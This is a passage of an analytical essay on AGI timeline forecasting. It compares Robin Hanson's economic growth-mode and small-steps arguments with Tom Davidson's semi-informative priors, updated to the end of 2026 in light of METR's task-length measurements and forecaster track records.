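Hanson's other method starts from world economic output over the last two million years. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits this history with a few exponential curves. In the version he prefers, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 909 years. The industrial economy is heading for a doubling time of about six years, but the transition is slow and the actual doubling time was still around 15 years.

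He then supposes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. He gave a simple version of this argument in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). The hunting economy doubled nine times, the farming economy seven times and the industrial economy ten times so far, so the next transition looks "already overdue". Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial economy also doubles 16 times, the transition comes around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would actually take until about 2098. After the transition, the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

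These dates are for a jump in growth, and AGI is only a possible cause of that jump. Hanson argues that improving one small sector couldn't produce such a jump, but that machines that replaced human labour could. He thought the best chance of getting such machines within a century was to scan human brains and copy them in software.

The main weakness is that there are few transitions to learn from. Hanson's paper gives dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on the curve and on which past mode he compares with industry. He also checked what the model would have predicted with data only up to 1900. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, but the date when industry would become dominant moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the model's timing is less reliable than its growth rates.

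Growth may instead have accelerated without separate modes, with a lot of noise. Hanson tried fitting a hyperbola, a smoothly accelerating curve, and found an average error of 10%, compared with under 2% for his exponentials. The exponentials have more adjustable parameters, which somewhat exaggerates their advantage. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* who had modelled the same history in detail doubted that sophisticated mathematics gives more insight than informal debate, because "the data are so bad".

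Some people find the predictions too fantastic, and Hanson replies that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. He later became a little more cautious about the conclusion. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but he changed this to "could see" in the later version quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*.

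Davidson used growth history too, in his other 2021 report, Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*. He gives some probability to explosive growth because we know too little to rule it out: growth has sped up greatly over history, and the detailed explanations may be wrong. He also notes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very well for labour.

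Some economists still expect a long delay. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies for the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. An economy growing at that rate doubles every 14 to 18 years, about the pace of Hanson's current industrial mode. If they are right, AGI could arrive years before it is visible in growth figures.

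### How outside views end up centuries apart

One of Hanson's methods implies that the next great change is overdue, while another puts it centuries away. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used investment and rates of return to reach a date in between, putting the move to much faster growth about a century and a half in the future. Davidson's central calendar-year rule gives a median of 2383, close to the 2392 you get from 5% progress in 20 years, but also a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

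So the choice of reference class accounts for only some of the disagreement. The spread of probability around the typical date matters just as much, and this was the subject of Hanson's complaint about low percentiles in the review. He had given a numerical example in the AI Impacts interview a year earlier. Suppose the average wait is two centuries. If the chance is the same every year, there is a half-percent chance of AGI next year, which Hanson calls "pretty high". But he thinks a constant chance is too optimistic. If progress comes in many small steps, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than two centuries, and AGI is very unlikely to arrive much earlier.

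A half-percent chance each year comes to 7.7% over 16 years, almost exactly Davidson's headline figure. With Hanson's small steps, the chance over the same period is practically zero.

Hanson's evidence for small steps comes from innovation in general. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and in every academic field the most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. He admits that AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go, looks like a larger step, but he considers it in line with the previous 70 years of computer innovation.

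Hanson's conclusion requires both that progress comes in small steps and that you know roughly how close AGI is. If you had no idea, he says, its arrival would still look fairly random to you. He thinks experienced researchers can tell that they are "not almost there", which Davidson's isolated person can't do. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly because Hanson trusts a kind of evidence that Davidson set aside.

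Hanson has since said that AGI "probably won't be here until 2150", in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated answer to a magazine's survey of experts. He recalls reading about impressive AI demonstrations in 1983, deciding that human-level AI must be near, and leaving his physics studies for Silicon Valley. He says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". That is a fair warning about demonstrations, but it is also a problem for his own survey, which asked people to judge those distances. He could answer that veterans judge them better than newcomers, but the survey can't show that.

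### The forecast at the end of 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, Davidson's central calendar-year rule will have 70 failures behind it and ten years left before the end of 2036:

10/(300 + 70 + 9) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

First-trial probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/100 give a 0.9% and 5.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In the central case, the original calculation gave 16/379. Each year without AGI lowers the numerator by one and leaves the denominator unchanged, so six years later the chance is 10/379. This drop is almost entirely due to there being fewer years left before 2037. The six extra failures hardly change the annual probability, and the forecast for the next 16 years, to the end of 2042, is still 4.2%.

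Davidson mentions that his method also works for someone in 2021 who could see that AGI wouldn't arrive within six years but knew nothing about the time after. If that person counted those six years as failures, they would already have put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 2.6%.

The estimate from the researcher-year rule also falls. If AI research kept growing at 11% a year, the rough conversion used earlier gives 25/499, or 5.0%, down from 8.0%.

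Spending on computation is harder to update, but it rose faster than Davidson's lower assumptions allowed. He assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million in his cheaper scenario and $1 billion in his year-by-year forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Steady growth from GPT-3's $4.6 million to the expensive scenario's $100 billion in 2036 would have reached only about $30 million by 2023. This suggests that the expensive scenario, which gave 13% instead of 7%, was the better guide in 2021. The forecast should not necessarily be above 13% now, because the computation used since then without producing AGI counts as failed trials.

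The prior alone could not produce the forecasts people used it to support. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI doesn't reach 20% until 2100, so Beckstead must have based much of his 20% for 2043 on other evidence.

There is far more of that evidence now. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a length of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that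 the explosion in capabilities is already happening.

This progress surprised most forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who most underestimated progress. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

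However, opinions based on current systems can change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a period when many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, followed within months by a large shift toward earlier dates. Davidson's prior barely changes in that time, which protects it from fashion but also prevents it from reflecting important developments.

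Davidson's warning that near-term predictions were too high made sense for the systems of 2021 but is much harder to defend for 2026. The evidence is still incomplete, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and AGI has to match people at virtually every cognitive task. Hanson would probably add that every boom has had impressive results, but METR's measure is better evidence than a collection of demonstrations because it tracks the same kind of ability over time.

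After 70 years without AGI, the central calendar-year rule gives a 79% chance that AGI arrives after 2126. Someone who thinks the systems of 2026 are at most a century away from AGI should rule out those dates, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 12%. Ruling out all dates after 2076 raises it to 22%. A much higher estimate would require evidence about the next ten years in particular, such as a reason to expect METR's trend to continue and spread beyond software.
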